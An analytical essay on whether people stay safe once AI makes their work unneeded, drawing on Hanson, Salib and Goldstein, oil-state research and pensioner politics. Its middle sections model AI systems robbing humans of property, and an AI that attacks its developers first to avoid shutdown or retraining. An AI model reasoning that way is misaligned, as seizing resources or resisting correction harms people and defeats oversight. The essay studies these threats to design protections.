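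Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. Manufacturers sold 533 million of these phones in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027. The average price rises partly because these models disappear, so a given phone will not become 50 per cent more expensive.

Data centres unintentionally deprive poorer people of phones by paying more for the memory. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outbid people for necessities in the same way. But today's buyers are companies that are run by people and sell services to people. Higher prices also encourage more supply. IDC expects the memory shortage to ease from the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and phone sales to grow again that year. The supply of land cannot grow like this, so a lasting rise in food prices or rents caused by AI would be a much more serious sign than an expensive phone.

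### Living under the same law

People can keep things that others want if the law protects their property. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that this protection matters more than whether future robots share our values. He compares choosing robots to choosing a country to live in. People would look for work, cheap goods they like, and safety from theft and violence, and hardly anyone would choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Somebody choosing a place to retire would care less about work but just as much about safety.

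Hanson expects people to be like retirees once robots are far more capable than people. They would have few skills to sell, but they could live on the income from their property as long as the robots respected their right to it. The robots would have a reason to do so if they used the laws that protect that property to settle their own disputes. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests strictly enforcing retirement and inheritance contracts, so that older generations can save for themselves and pay younger ones to stay loyal.

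A reader replied that developers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. Hanson's proposal is therefore most useful if robots would obey the law out of self-interest, even without good values.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how that could work. A powerful AI dealing with one person alone would take the person's property whenever that was more profitable than trade. In a large group, however, the members can agree to side with anyone who is attacked. An AI that wants to rob people must persuade a majority to join it, and anyone it approaches might report it. Even a successful robbery sets a precedent, so those who took part have to worry that they might be robbed next.

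A simple model gives an idea of how much the precedent would deter them. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and AI systems are deciding whether to take it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An AI system with wealth W would then have W ÷ (1 − h). Let p be the chance that the others later rob it of everything, and suppose there is no such risk if it leaves people alone. Joining the robbery pays if

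(1 − p) × W ÷ (1 − h) > W

which simplifies to h > p. If people own 1 per cent of all wealth, a 2 per cent risk of being robbed later is enough to protect them. If they own half, the risk has to be above 50 per cent. People would therefore be safer under this kind of law once they were a small and relatively poor minority. They would be in most danger if AI systems became powerful while people still owned nearly everything.

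The risk p also depends on whether the robbers can limit the robbery to one group. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between two groups makes it easier to rob one without frightening the other. Georgia's citizens took Cherokee land without endangering their own farms, so p was close to zero and even a small gain was worth having. Humans and machines are at least as easy to tell apart as Georgians and Cherokee were. The post suggests blurring the line through many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and friendships and business between humans and machines. It also warns against having separate laws for each group.

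None of this restrains a single AI that is stronger than everyone else combined, since it needs no allies.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would also put people and AI systems under the same law, starting with contract law. Today AI systems are their developers' property. If a company finds that a system has the wrong goals, it will want to switch the system off or retrain it, and a capable system will have an incentive to prevent this. Each side then has reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

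A promise not to switch AI systems off would not solve the problem, because people could break it whenever they liked. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

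The number of trades matters less than how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the simple model and say that including it would generally only mean more trades. But if each trade is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before because it comes later, the total never passes 3,000, which is still less than an attack is worth.

Their proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems might trade with people for land or other resources, but only until people had sold those resources. If human work then had no value, the rights they propose would no longer keep people safe. Their proposal is mainly a way to keep peace with people who are still useful, while Hanson's is meant to work for people who are not.

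The prospect of losses from war could protect people even when trade does not. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so the AI side should accept any settlement that leaves people up to 60 per cent. If AI were 99 per cent likely to win and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, it could expect 94 per cent from fighting and would leave people at most 6 per cent. In a very rich world, 6 per cent could support everybody comfortably. The share falls to nothing as AI becomes certain of winning while destroying little. Salib and Goldstein mention that people could make victory less valuable to AI by preparing to destroy resources if they lost, as retreating armies have burned crops.

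### The intelligence curse

Governments might stop protecting people before any AI system became strong enough to attack them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies and governments that earn their money from AI, like governments that depend on oil, would have little reason to keep people healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues also make the comparison with oil states.

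Research on oil states supports part of this comparison. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He thought this was because their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profits.

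That timing fits the idea that the effect depends on who receives the money. But there is much more evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power than that it destroys established democracies.

Norway was a democracy long before companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. Its government taxes oil profits heavily and puts the proceeds into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Under its budget rule, it aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Norway's experience suggests that a democracy can share out a windfall if it already works well when the money arrives. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people are not needed, because most Norwegians of working age have jobs and their taxes still pay for most of what the government does.

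Qatar comes closer to that condition. Roughly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Citizens have little political power and their work is hardly needed, but they live much better than many of the foreigners the economy depends on. Citizens get free health care and schooling, and many have well-paid government jobs, while many foreign workers have suffered low pay, dangerous heat and employers who kept their passports.

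Equatorial Guinea's rulers also had little need of taxpayers. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head in the 2000s, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family grew extremely wealthy. Oil money allows rulers to neglect their people but does not force them to. Qatar's rulers have relatively few citizens to provide for, are related to some of them and want the loyalty of the rest. The owners of AI companies would have much weaker ties to most of humanity than Qatar's rulers have to their citizens.

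Oil states may also understate the danger, because even the worst of them still need soldiers and police who will obey orders.

### Why pensioners are safe

Democracies already protect many people who do not work. Governments in rich countries commonly spend 8 per cent or more of national income on pensions, although most pensioners will never produce anything for sale again. This suggests that being unneeded is not enough on its own to make people insecure.

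Pensioners might be safe because they vote, because younger people love them, or because other people's work pays for them. Comparing them with children helps to separate the first two explanations. Children are loved at least as much, and they will work one day, but they cannot vote. In 1959 about 35 per cent of older Americans were poor by the official measure, against 27 per cent of children. In recent years about 10 per cent of older people and 15 per cent of children have been poor. The demographer Samuel Preston noticed this reversal in 1984 and attributed it partly to the voting power of older people. Pensioners have also paid into the system for decades, so some of the difference may come from a belief that they have earned their pensions.

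A rougher comparison is between the Aboriginal stockmen and the black South African farm workers who lost their jobs. The stockmen, who could vote, fared better than the South Africans, who could not. But Australia was also richer and had far fewer people to support.

Affection has failed to protect people who had no votes or courts to rely on. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, and its officials chose victims partly because they could not work. Many had families who loved them. Protests by relatives and churches helped end the central gassing programme in August 1941, after about 70,000 deaths, but doctors kept killing patients with drugs and by starvation.

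Votes are therefore probably the best single explanation of pensioners' security, but votes work only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. Pensioners' own work is not needed, but their society still runs on other people's work, and it would no longer do so if AI replaced the officials, judges and soldiers as well.

Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old. If they robbed pensioners, they would set a precedent that would later hurt them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that a similar concern about precedent might protect people from AI. An AI system will never become an old human, so it lacks the workers' reason to protect people, but it might expect newer models to overtake it. If AI systems could own property, the older ones would want a law that let them keep it after they were no longer useful, and the same law could protect people. This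 would work only if the newer models also expected to be overtaken, and if they did not treat obsolete humans differently from obsolete machines.
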